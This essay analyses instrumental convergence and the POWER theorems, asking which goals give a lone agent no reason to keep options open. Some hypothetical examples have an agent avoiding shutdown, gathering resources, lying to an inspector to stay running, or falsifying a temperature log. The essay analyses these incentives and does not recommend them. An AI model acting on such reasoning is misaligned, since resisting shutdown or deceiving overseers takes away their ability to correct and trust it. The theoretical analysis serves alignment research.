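# Goals for which keeping options open is worthless or harmful to a lone agent

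## The claim that most goals gain from open options

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. A program that runs a paperclip factory and a program that searches for large prime numbers have no final goal in common, but both need electricity, and neither can make progress once it is switched off. Writers on advanced AI use the thesis to predict the behaviour of systems whose goals nobody knows yet. They argue that such systems will probably try to stay switched on, gather resources and keep their options open, whatever their final goals are.

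The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He hedged most of them. For instance, his argument for self-preservation covers only agents with a goal that "extends some way into the future".

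Bostrom credited the idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, described a handful of "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that values only chess has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. The same argument applies to acquiring space, time, free energy and matter, since having more of them helps with "almost all goals".

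Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that certain means would help fulfil a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents will in fact pursue those means. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would further many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Goals for which open options are worthless or harmful are exceptions to the first, weaker claim. An agent with such a goal has no instrumental reason to keep its options open, so it doesn't need other values to stop it from doing so.

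### Why options can stand in for survival and resources

An option is a course of action, or the future it leads to, that the agent can still choose. Most items on Bostrom's list are ways to keep or gain options. An agent that is switched off has none, and money, energy and tools make more plans possible. "Power" in the everyday sense is close to having many such plans available.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this into a small formal model. Their agent acts in a universe of separate regions. Its resources determine which actions it can take in each region, and its goal assigns a value to the final state of the whole universe. They observed that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and so "are never detrimental", unless the goal itself contains a specific reason to avoid them. The agent picks the best plan available,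 so adding a plan can't lower the value it gets. If its plans are worth 3 and 7, it gets 7. A new plan worth 5 leaves the result at 7, and a new plan worth 9 raises it to 9.

That argument shows that more options never hurt an agent of this kind, but not that they usually help, which is what instrumental convergence needs. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, extra resources have positive value only if the best strategy the agent could hope for includes an action that requires them. Finding out how many goals meet this condition requires a way of counting goals.

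### A map with three exits

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, counted the goals that gain from open options in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at a given step. In each state the agent picks an *action*, and fixed rules, which may include chance, determine the next state from the current state and action alone. Each state has a numerical *reward*, and the full list of rewards represents the agent's goal.

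The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives on the next step and 0.81 if it arrives two steps from now. A reward of 1 on every step, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects a higher discounted total. An *absorbing state* is one that the agent cannot leave, such as permanent shutdown.

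The paper's running example is a map of eight states. The original labels are symbols and arrows; plain names are easier to follow.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Off, Left hall, Right hall |
| Off | Off |
| Left hall | Left A, Left B |
| Left A | Left A, Left B |
| Left B | Left A |
| Right hall | Right A, Right B |
| Right A | Right A, Right B |
| Right B | Right A, Right B |

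The agent leaves Start by one of three exits and can never come back. One exit leads to Off, which is absorbing. Each of the other two leads through a hall into a pair of connected rooms. The pairs differ only in that the agent can stay in Right B for as long as it likes, but must return from Left B to Left A on the next step. The agent therefore has every option on the right that it has on the left, plus the option of staying in Right B.

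Turner and colleagues measure how much a state offers with a quantity they call POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word. It is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from that state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward of state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s. E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control which state it starts in. The factor in front rescales the total to a per-step figure, so an agent that collects reward r on every later step scores r.

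Suppose every state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. In Off the agent has one possible future, worth one draw, which averages 1/2. In Right A it can settle in whichever of the two right-hand rooms has the higher reward. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, and this is the POWER of Right A at every discount factor. The POWER of Left A is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because an agent that prefers Left B can be there only every other step.

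These figures depend on the distribution. If we average over reward functions that give reward only in Off, then Off has the highest POWER on the map. Ranking states by POWER under one convenient distribution therefore establishes little, and the claim needs an argument that holds for any starting distribution.

### Swapping the rewards

Take any goal for which going left is optimal and going right is not. Swap the rewards of Left hall and Right hall, of Left A and Right A, and of Left B and Right B, leaving Start and Off unchanged. Every left route has a matching right route that now gives the same total reward the left route gave before, so the right side is now worth at least what the left side was worth. Every left route now gives what its matching right route gave before, so the left side is now worth at most what the right side was worth. Since the left side was worth more before the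 swap, going right is now optimal and going left is not.

Swapping a second time restores the original goal, so two different left-favouring goals can never turn into the same right-favouring one. Left-favouring goals therefore cannot outnumber right-favouring goals.

With γ = 0.9, a goal that gives a reward of 1 in Left A and 0 everywhere else makes the left exit worth 8.1 and the right exit worth 0. The swap reverses these values. But some goals favour the right both before and after the swap. If Left B and Right B each give a reward of 1 and nothing else does, the swap changes nothing. The agent can stay in Right B for a total of 8.1, but on the left it has to keep passing through the room with no reward and collects only about 4.26. Because of goals like this one, more goals favour the right than the left.

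"Most" has a technical meaning in these results. Each reward function yields a collection of all the goals obtainable by reassigning its rewards among the states. One action beats another for most goals if, in every such collection, at least as many goals favour the first action as favour the second. Goals that favour neither are not counted. "Most" is commonly paraphrased as "at least half of the reassignments", which is accurate only if ties count in favour of the first action.

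This claim is weaker than it sounds, as can be checked by hand on this small map. If exactly one state pays 1 and the rest pay 0, there are eight reassignments. Left and right are each best in three of them and Off is best in one. The last puts the reward on Start, where it doesn't affect the choice. If two states pay 1, there are 28 reassignments. At γ = 0.9, the right exit is the only best choice in ten, the left exit in eight and Off in seven, while left and right tie for best in the other three. Right therefore beats left "for most goals" here, even though it is the only best exit for just over a third of them.

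Random goals give similar results. When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the right exit is best for about 47 percent of goals, the left exit for about 29 percent and Off for about 24 percent.

### The two results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 in Turner and colleagues generalises the swap. Suppose the agent stands at a state s and can take action a or action b, and suppose the futures available after a contain a copy of the futures available after b. "Copy" means that some exchange of states in pairs, like the one above, carries every future that starts with b onto a future that starts with a. Two conclusions follow, each with a condition of its own:

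- If the agent can never return to s after taking b, then for most reward distributions a leads to at least as much POWER as b.
- If the only way from s into the territory beyond a and b is to take one of those two actions (or one with identical effects) straight away, then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal, again for most distributions.

Both hold at every discount factor. If a also opens up a future that is uniquely best for at least one goal, the comparison no longer holds equally in both directions for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Staying in Right B is such a future, but alternating between Right A and Right B is not, because settling in the better of the two always does at least as well.

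The weak point is the requirement of an exact copy. The authors themselves call the necessary symmetries hard to satisfy, and one irregular passage in a real environment can spoil the match. Their second group of results requires less symmetry but fixes the agent's time preference at γ = 1. These results cover agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the final pattern of movement matters.

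Corollary 6.14 belongs to this group. It applies when the agent can reach at least two different states in which it could remain forever. For most goals, ending up somewhere other than any given one of these states is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. If the agent can reach a third such state, the reverse no longer holds.

The corollary applies to shutdown, but also to a spot in the middle of a room where a robot might stand idle, or to the one resting place the designers had hoped for. For the spot in the room, it implies only that the robot tends not to stay there; the robot may still cross it any number of times. Shutdown differs because it is absorbing, meaning that an agent cannot leave it, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must never enter it.

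The paper illustrates the claim with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the ghosts' usual rules of movement but replacing the score with an arbitrary reward function. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state permanently, whereas a player who turns the other way can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. So for most reward functions, a player with γ = 1 does best to avoid being caught, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the real score.

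For agents that are very patient but not infinitely so, a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists at discount factors close enough to 1, because POWER changes continuously with γ. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work. A move towards higher POWER is not always optimal for most goals, since the paper's appendix contains a map on which such a move is a detour for most of them.

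### What the theorems leave room for

Every collection of reassignments contains goals that favour the smallest branch. Any reward function on the eight-state map can be reassigned so that Off has the highest reward. An agent that heads straight for Off then collects that reward on every step from the next one onwards. No plan can collect more per step, so going there at once is optimal, however patient the agent is. If the eight rewards are all different, one reassignment in eight gives Off the highest reward, and some others favour Off as well. The theorem allows for such goals, so a single example does not refute it.

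The informal thesis also allows for exceptions. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, presents it as a claim about defaults and majorities. The article gives the exception of an agent that is penalised for its impact on the world and whose goals need only limited effort in a limited region. It suggests a threshold of 90 percent of goals for calling a strategy convergent, but admits that the figure is arbitrary. The theorem's "most" can hold even when the favoured action is optimal for far fewer goals than that, so the theorem gives the informal thesis less support than people who cite it may think. Whether all reassignments deserve equal weight is also disputed. The paper that presents the theorem notes that designers do not pick reward functions at random.

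The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to a range of other decision procedures, including ones that learn. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports lower bounds on the strength of the tendency to seek power. The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

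A year later, in May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the earlier result, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to predict how trained systems will behave, but it doesn't change the count of goals that gain from open options.

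### A lone agent, and two ways for an option to fail

A lone agent is one whose surroundings respond by fixed rules, so no other agent adapts its strategy to what the lone agent does. The agent in a Markov decision process is alone by definition. The player in Pac-Man is also a lone agent, because the ghosts that chase the player follow a set routine.

The restriction to a lone agent matters because rivals and partners create exceptions that everyone in this debate already accepts. Omohundro described one in his talk, crediting Carl Shulman. An agent may gain by giving itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and letting its opponents see that desire. Bostrom made a similar point about an agent that adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal so that others will trade with it. In both cases the agent benefits from ruling out a course of action because others change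 their plans in response. Without other agents, the argument about maxima appears to leave no way for an extra option to do harm.

There are two kinds of exception to this claim. An option is *worthless* if the best result the agent can expect, judged by its own goal, is the same with or without the option, holding everything else fixed. It is *harmful* if that result is worse with the option. The agent would be indifferent to losing a worthless option, but would give something up to be rid of a harmful one.

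For a goal that gives a reward of 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere, both halls on the map are worthless. If they were bricked up, the agent would still collect its total of 9 at γ = 0.9. They are not harmful, since the agent can ignore an open door without lowering its total. If the agent could also wait at Start for one step before choosing, waiting would keep all three exits open but cut the total to 8.1. Delay can therefore make keeping options open a net loss even when none of the options is harmful in itself.

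The argument about maxima assumes that an agent can leave an option unused and be no worse off than if it had never had it. Keeping options open is harmful in the strict sense only if this assumption fails. For a lone agent, it can fail if the goal concerns the agent's own menu (the options it will choose from later), if the agent cannot count on its later self to leave the option alone, or if its surroundings respond, by fixed rules, to what is on the menu.

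## When an extra option is worth nothing or less

Economists call a preference over menus *monotone* if every menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, built a theory of choice among menus on this condition. He also allowed a menu that combines two others to be strictly better than either. His theorem shows that someone with such preferences chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes.

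Suppose a diner books a restaurant today for a meal next week. One restaurant serves only fish, another only meat, and a third serves both. Next week the diner will be in one of two equally likely moods. In the first, fish is worth 8 and meat 3; in the second, fish is worth 2 and meat 7. Either specialist restaurant is worth 5 on average. The third is worth 7.5, because the diner will order fish in the first mood and meat in the second. Sadowski writes Kreps's general rule as

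V(A) = Σ π(s) × max u_s(x)

A is the menu, π(s) is the probability of mood s, and u_s(x) is the value of dish x in that mood. The maximum is over the dishes on the menu, and the sum is over the moods.

If only one mood is possible, the third restaurant is worth the same as the better of the other two. An extra option can therefore be worth nothing without violating monotonicity. A longer menu adds value only when the agent doesn't yet know which item will be best.

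Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a related result for agents whose goals nobody knows. Suppose one branch of a decision tree offers every gamble over outcomes that another branch offers, and at least one more. An agent with a randomly drawn goal is then more likely to take the larger branch, if it settles ties at random. But ties may account for most of its chance of doing so. If one branch offers ten outcomes and the other adds an eleventh, the eleventh is the best for only one goal in eleven. An agent with any other goal gains nothing from the extra outcome and chooses between the branches at random, so overall the larger branch is chosen six times in eleven.

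Tarsney needs a stronger condition to show that the larger branch is better for practically every goal. That branch has to extend what the agent can achieve in every direction, as more money or computing power might. He concedes that real choices rarely meet even the weaker condition, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

### Two sites, one of which pays

The expected gain from being able to choose later, compared with the best commitment made now, is the option value:

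option value = E[max] − max E

E[max] is the average result when the agent learns the true state of the world and then picks the best act, while max E is the best average result it can get by picking an act before learning anything.

Suppose one of two mining sites pays 10 and the other pays nothing, each is equally likely to be the one that pays, and the agent can dig at only one. Committing to either site now is worth 5. If the agent can wait at a cost of c and learn which site pays, waiting is worth 10 − c. The option value is 10 − 5 = 5, so waiting is better if c is below 5.

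If the agent already knows which site yields 10, committing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − c. The option value is zero, so waiting only loses c. Partial knowledge reduces the option value without eliminating it. An agent that is 90 percent sure of one site expects 9 from committing now, which leaves an option value of 1.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible decisions such as developing wild land, and called the idea quasi-option value or option value. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the agent is uncertain, cannot undo the commitment, and has a chance to learn. If the agent could dig at the wrong site and then move to the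 other without losing anything, it would gain nothing by waiting.

The learning also has to come from waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. If only digging reveals where the ore is, an agent that waits learns nothing, loses c, and still expects 5 from its choice.

Arrow and Fisher's quantity is the value that learning adds to waiting, even if waiting is a bad plan, which makes it slightly different from the quantity in the formula above. Suppose a buyer offers 12 for the rights to both sites. The chance to learn still raises the value of waiting from 5 to 10, but the agent should sell, so the information is worth nothing to it. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) draws this distinction between the value of an option and the value of information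 in the decision as a whole.

### Free information

The waiting agent gains because it learns something before it chooses. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces versions of the idea back to Leonard Savage's 1954 work and to two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

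The proof compares choosing an act before seeing an experiment's result with choosing one afterwards. For each result k and act j, let g(k, j) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected payoff of the act given that result. In a table of these values with a row for each result and a column for each act, an agent that chooses first gets the largest column total, max over j of Σ over k of g(k, j). An agent that looks first gets the sum of the largest entries in each row, Σ over k of max over j of g(k, j). The second figure can't be smaller, because an agent that looks first could still pick the same act in every row and get that act's column total.

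The argument about menus also applies to free observations. As Tarsney notes, a free observation leaves every old plan available, since the agent can ignore what it sees. It also adds plans such as "dig left if the survey favours left, and otherwise dig right".

The two figures are equal if the same act is best after every possible result, so an agent can be uncertain, learn something relevant and still gain nothing. For example, suppose the agent that is 90 percent sure of the left site can get a survey that identifies the correct site 80 percent of the time. It will dig at the left site whatever the result, because even a result favoring the right site only lowers its confidence in the left site to about 69 percent. The survey is worthless to this agent, although a perfect one would be worth 1.

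Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The observation must be free, and it must not change the thing observed. He illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns the truth and then picks the worst act available. Such an agent would get a payoff of zero once it knew the site, so it would do better to commit without looking, for an expected payoff of 5.

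Some philosophers reject the theorem as a general rule. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion plainly false, while Wheeler replies that learning has a hidden downside in all the supposed exceptions. The harder cases depend on how the agent evaluates its acts. Skyrms describes one in which an experimenter predicts what the agent will do and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be, so it takes only the opaque box.

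Now the predictor offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box before it chooses, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. The evidential agent expects that it would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw. Taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent refuses to look. Its goal stays the same, but it expects that looking would lead it to make a choice it now wants to rule out.

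In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow propose a narrower rule that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question. They hold that looking first is rational only if it is a way of doing this. The rule also fits the unhelpful survey, where the agent learns the answer but acts the same whatever it is.

### What has to hold for an option to be worth keeping

The case for keeping options open depends on six premises. Each row of the table changes the two-site example so that one premise fails. Apart from that change, waiting is free and reveals which site pays, so the starting values are 10 for waiting and 5 for committing now.

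| Premise | A way for it to fail | Waiting | Committing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is uncertainty that time will resolve | The agent already knows which site pays | 10 | 10 |
| Upkeep is free | Holding claims on both sites costs 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Delay is free | The payout shrinks by 7 before the answer arrives | 3 | 5 |
| Deliberation is free | Working out the answer from the survey costs 8 | 2 | 5 |
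| The later chooser shares the present goal | The later chooser prefers the empty site | 0 | 5 |
| Value does not depend on the menu itself | The agent values having no choice left at 6 | 10 | 11 |

When the agent already knows the answer, the second site is worthless but harmless. Upkeep, delay and deliberation make it a mistake to keep both sites open, but being offered a site does no harm to an agent that can drop it without loss. Discounting has the same effect as a shrinking payout.

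In the last two rows the option itself is harmful, and the agent might give something up to get rid of it. Kreps's monotonicity condition rules out such preferences. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) relaxed it and extended his analysis to agents that sometimes prefer to commit themselves.

Even when a premise fails, keeping options open can still be the better plan if the resulting loss is small. If the claims on both sites cost 2 to hold instead of 6, waiting is worth 8 and remains the better plan. The exceptions are therefore goals and situations in which the loss from keeping options open exceeds the option value. Even a small loss is enough when the option value is close to zero, as it is for an agent that knows both what it wants and how to get it.

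### The cost of a long list

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that a larger menu isn't always an advantage, because it takes more deliberation, and he thinks it can be rational to prefer a curated list. He adds that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Of these drawbacks, only the extra deliberation applies to a lone agent.

Suppose each option's value is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the agent loses 0.04 for each option it examines. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so examining all n options is worth n/(n + 1) − 0.04n on average. That is 0.46 for one option, 0.64 for four, about 0.51 for ten, and about 0.15 for twenty.

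I think adding sixteen options to a list of four can't make an agent worse off if it can stop reading whenever it likes, but only if skipping an option takes no time or effort and the extra options don't make the good ones harder to find. If four good options are mixed at random with sixteen poor ones, an agent that stops early may miss all the good ones. A curated list avoids this problem because somebody else has already removed the poor options.

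An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives an extreme example of options that are hard to find. Their agent can go left or right, and at each step it has 10^(10^10) possible actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

An agent that knew every route would have more POWER on the right, where it could pick the best of three end states, than on the left, where it could pick the better of two. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 1, its POWER would be 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find two of the three end states on the right. As far as it knows, the right leads to a single end state worth 1/2 on average, so the left gives it more power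 in practice. The hidden options don't harm the agent, but they are worthless until it finds them.

A more intelligent agent would presumably need less time and effort to deliberate. Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would therefore seek resources and technology more readily than humans do, because doing so would have smaller downsides for it. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This seems to me only partly right for deliberation. A faster machine finishes the same search in less time, whatever it wants, but how much that time matters depends on its goal. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources it doesn't need would just delay the delivery.

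### When the move with more POWER is a detour

Delay also explains why a move towards greater POWER can be a mistake for most goals. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a map on which an agent can go north or north-east. With a discount factor of 1 and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of random goals, and going north-east for the rest.

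A map with three rooms produces the same figures. From Start, the agent can go north to the Upper room or north-east to the Middle room. From Upper, it can stay or move to Middle. From Middle, it can stay or move to Lower, which it cannot leave. The agent can therefore settle in any of three rooms if it goes to Upper, but only two if it goes to Middle, which is why the figures are 3/4 and 2/3.

Each room has a one-in-three chance of having the highest reward. If Upper has it, the agent should go there and stay. If Middle or Lower has it, a sufficiently patient agent should go straight to Middle, because passing through Upper wastes a step. For example, if the rewards are 0.2 in Upper, 0.5 in Middle and 0.9 in Lower, the detour replaces one step in Lower with one in Upper, a one-time loss of about 0.7.

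That loss has no effect on POWER at a discount factor of 1, because a single bad step disappears in the long-run average. But the goals that favour Upper gain an average of 1/4 on every step. They make up a third of all goals, so the overall gain is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues describe POWER as following the mean result across goals, while the share of goals for which a move is optimal behaves more like a median. A large gain for a minority of goals can raise the mean even though the majority would do slightly better with the other move.

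The detour arises because the two routes lead to some of the same places. Turner and colleagues show that the two measures agree at a fork where the routes share no long-run outcomes and one route's set of outcomes contains a copy of the other's. They expect such forks to be reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions, so the three-room map is no reason to dismiss their main results.

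The example does show that POWER differs from the option value of an agent that knows its goal. Both involve the average of a maximum, but POWER averages over goals, and only the person studying the agent is uncertain about those. If the agent had to leave Start before learning which room had the highest reward, and found out on arrival, it would do best to go north every time. An agent that knows the rewards from the beginning learns nothing by keeping Upper available. For two thirds of goals, it would only be giving up reward for a room it will never use.

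## Goals about the present moment or about one's own acts

Keeping an option open usually means giving up something now for a benefit that can only come later. An agent whose goal ignores everything after the present has no reason to do this. Three kinds of goal come close to this, and they differ in how much of the future they count. In the table, s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is the act the agent chooses then, and h_t is what the agent knows about the past at that time. R and f assign values, and T is a fixed date.

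| Kind of goal | What the agent counts at time t | Later options that can matter to it |
|---|---|---|
| Present-state ("the room is warm now") | R(s_t) | None |
| Fixed-moment ("the room is warm at noon tomorrow") | R(s_T) | Those it can use before T |
| Act-based ("answer this question truthfully") | f(a_t, h_t) | None |

The last column follows from the usual account of instrumental reasons. As Sharadin states it in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has no such reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Likewise, saving money for next year does not promote a goal that depends only on today's answer.

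### The state of the world now

Read strictly, a goal about the present state gives the agent no guidance. The present state is already settled when the agent chooses, so every act is equally good. The goal can guide choice only if "now" includes the state that the act immediately produces.

Suppose a heating robot's only goal is to make the room as warm as possible one minute from now. It can burn its last fuel to make the room a tenth of a degree warmer, or save the fuel for the night. It burns the fuel, because its goal doesn't include the temperature at night. If both acts gave the same temperature in one minute, the robot would be indifferent and might save the fuel by chance, so later options are worthless to it but not harmful.

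A minute later, the robot's goal is about a new present moment, and it would do better if it still had the fuel it just burnt. But the earlier goal did not include this later one. A discounted sum of rewards is different because it gives every later state some weight, however small.

### Noon tomorrow

Suppose an agent wants a greenhouse to be at 20 degrees at noon tomorrow and wants nothing else. It has one heater, which will work with probability 0.9. A second, independent heater would raise the chance of success to 0.99, so having it available is worth 0.09 on a scale where success is worth 1. After noon, neither the heaters nor the agent's own survival has any value to the agent.

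Options lose their value to the agent on the date the goal sets, but the goal doesn't limit how much the agent wants them before then. If the date is noon a century from now, the agent has reason to guard the greenhouse, store fuel and stay switched on until then. For most of that time, it would be hard to tell apart from an agent with an unlimited horizon.

The expiry also depends on the agent knowing the time. If at one minute past noon it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its clock is fast and noon is still to come, the second heater is still worth 0.0009. This value is small, but an agent with no other goal has no better use for its effort.

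An agent whose goal concerns the noon reading in a temperature log has a reason to protect or falsify the log after noon, because the log can still change. An agent that cares about the actual temperature at noon has neither reason once noon has passed.

### "Keep things as they are now"

This sounds like a modest request about the present, but it has at least four readings:

- The world should be as it is at this moment. It already is, so there is nothing to do.
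- The agent should not change anything itself. Doing nothing satisfies this, even if other causes change the world.
- The world should be as it is now on some later date. The agent may change anything in the meantime, provided it puts everything back.
- The world should be as it is now at every later moment. This is a long-term goal, and a demanding one.

A vase on a shelf in an earthquake-prone region might have a 10 percent chance of breaking each year, or 1 percent if the agent stays on guard and reinforces the building. Over twenty years, counting at the end of each year, the agent can expect the vase to be intact for about 7.9 years without protection and 18.0 with it. The agent therefore has a strong reason to keep control of the building and to stay switched on. If the "things" in its goal include the agent, it has a further reason to stay on, because switching it off would be a change.

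Protection also changes the world. If the goal counts the reinforced building as a loss equal to more than about ten years of an intact vase, leaving the shelf alone is better. So even on the fourth reading, how much control the agent wants depends on which changes the goal counts and how heavily, which the words "as they are now" don't specify.

### Why a goal need not be about outcomes

Goals about acts may look irrational to anyone who knows the *coherence arguments*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have used to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to these arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources by its own standards, so a highly capable agent should appear consistent. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, discusses a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to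 Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if they care only about which city they are in, but not if they like going round in circles.

Ngo was largely defending a point that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made in 2018, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) as long as an "outcome" can be a whole history of the world. The function gives the top score to exactly the histories in which the agent makes the choices it actually makes. Consistency alone therefore doesn't commit an agent to caring about future states. Ngo later added a note that he no longer trusted his two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the post's general argument.

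Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments do push agents towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. But they only push agents that have preferences about outcomes. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Berkeley has a reason to stop travelling in circles. If an agent cares only about its present act, nothing that happens afterwards is a loss by its own standards.

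Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules, or who aim to act virtuously, are better described as caring about histories than about states. That is plausible, but many goals about histories still give an agent reason to keep its options open. One of Ngo's examples is the wish to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. No single state of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or false. But an agent with this goal has good reason to protect copies, libraries and readers for the whole thousand years. Later options stop mattering only if the goal ignores what happens after the present act.

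### Honouring a rule or maximising how often one honours it

An agent can treat "never lie" as a rule for each act, or it can try to increase its truthful answers or reduce its lies over its lifetime. Suppose an agent answers ten questions a day. An inspector asks it a question and, by a fixed rule, will switch it off tonight if it answers truthfully. If it lies, it will run for another hundred days and give a thousand truthful answers.

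| What the goal counts | Truth, then shutdown | One lie, then 100 more days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the present answer is truthful | 1 | 0 | Truth |
| Truthful answers from now on (more is better) | 1 | 1,000 | Lie |
| Lies from now on (fewer is better) | 0 | 1 | Truth |

An agent that tries to give as many truthful answers as possible has a reason to survive and gather resources. More hardware would let it answer more questions, and it would gain by persuading people to ask it millions of trivial ones. An agent that only aims to answer truthfully in the present has no use for any of this. A comment on the forum post *Against Instrumental Convergence* makes much the same distinction between an AI that does something and an AI that has the goal of doing it.

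Minimising lies gives the same answer as honouring the rule in the inspector's case, but the two goals can require different actions. Suppose a fault makes the agent lie about once in every thousand answers. Running for another hundred days would then add one expected lie, while shutting down would add none, so an agent that minimises lies should shut itself down. Suppose instead that the agent cannot shut itself down, and that a worse fault will make it lie five times next week. To minimise lies, it should tell a technician one lie today if that is the only way to get the fault repaired in time, whereas an agent that honours the rule now would refuse.

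Moral philosophers call a rule *agent-relative* if it gives each agent an aim about that agent's own conduct. "I must not lie" is agent-relative, whereas "there should be fewer lies" could justify one lie that stops five other people from lying. A rule is *time-relative* if, at each moment, it concerns what the agent does at that moment. If "I must not lie" were not time-relative, it would allow an agent to lie today to prevent five of their own lies next week. Defenders of such rules usually reject both trades.

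Some philosophers rewrite moral rules as rankings of outcomes, which is called consequentializing. For "never lie", the ranking must be relative to both the agent and the time. At five o'clock, the agent must rank every outcome in which it lies at five o'clock below every outcome in which it doesn't. If the ranking leaves out the time, the goal becomes minimising lies. Paul Hurley rejects the focus on outcomes altogether. According to a 2026 review of his *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, he thinks consequentialism seems unavoidable partly because of common views about what an action is.

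Someone can make a similar mistake when writing an act-based goal as a reward function. If the function gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent follows its rule, breaking the rule once to avoid shutdown can raise the total, as it does in the table. The function could prevent this by giving no reward from the first breach onwards. But if the rule allows several acts, the agent will still prefer whichever keeps it running longest. To represent an agent that only honours the rule, one must compare the acts at each step without counting later rewards.

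### Rules on top of a long-term goal

An agent can also combine a rule with a goal about the future. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. In the paper's model, the agent compares acts first by their expected "deontic weight", a measure of how well it would keep its duties, and uses expected value only to break ties. To allow for small risks, the agent rounds the expected weight. If killing someone weighs −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth, a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, and the agent can then decide by the value of the trip.

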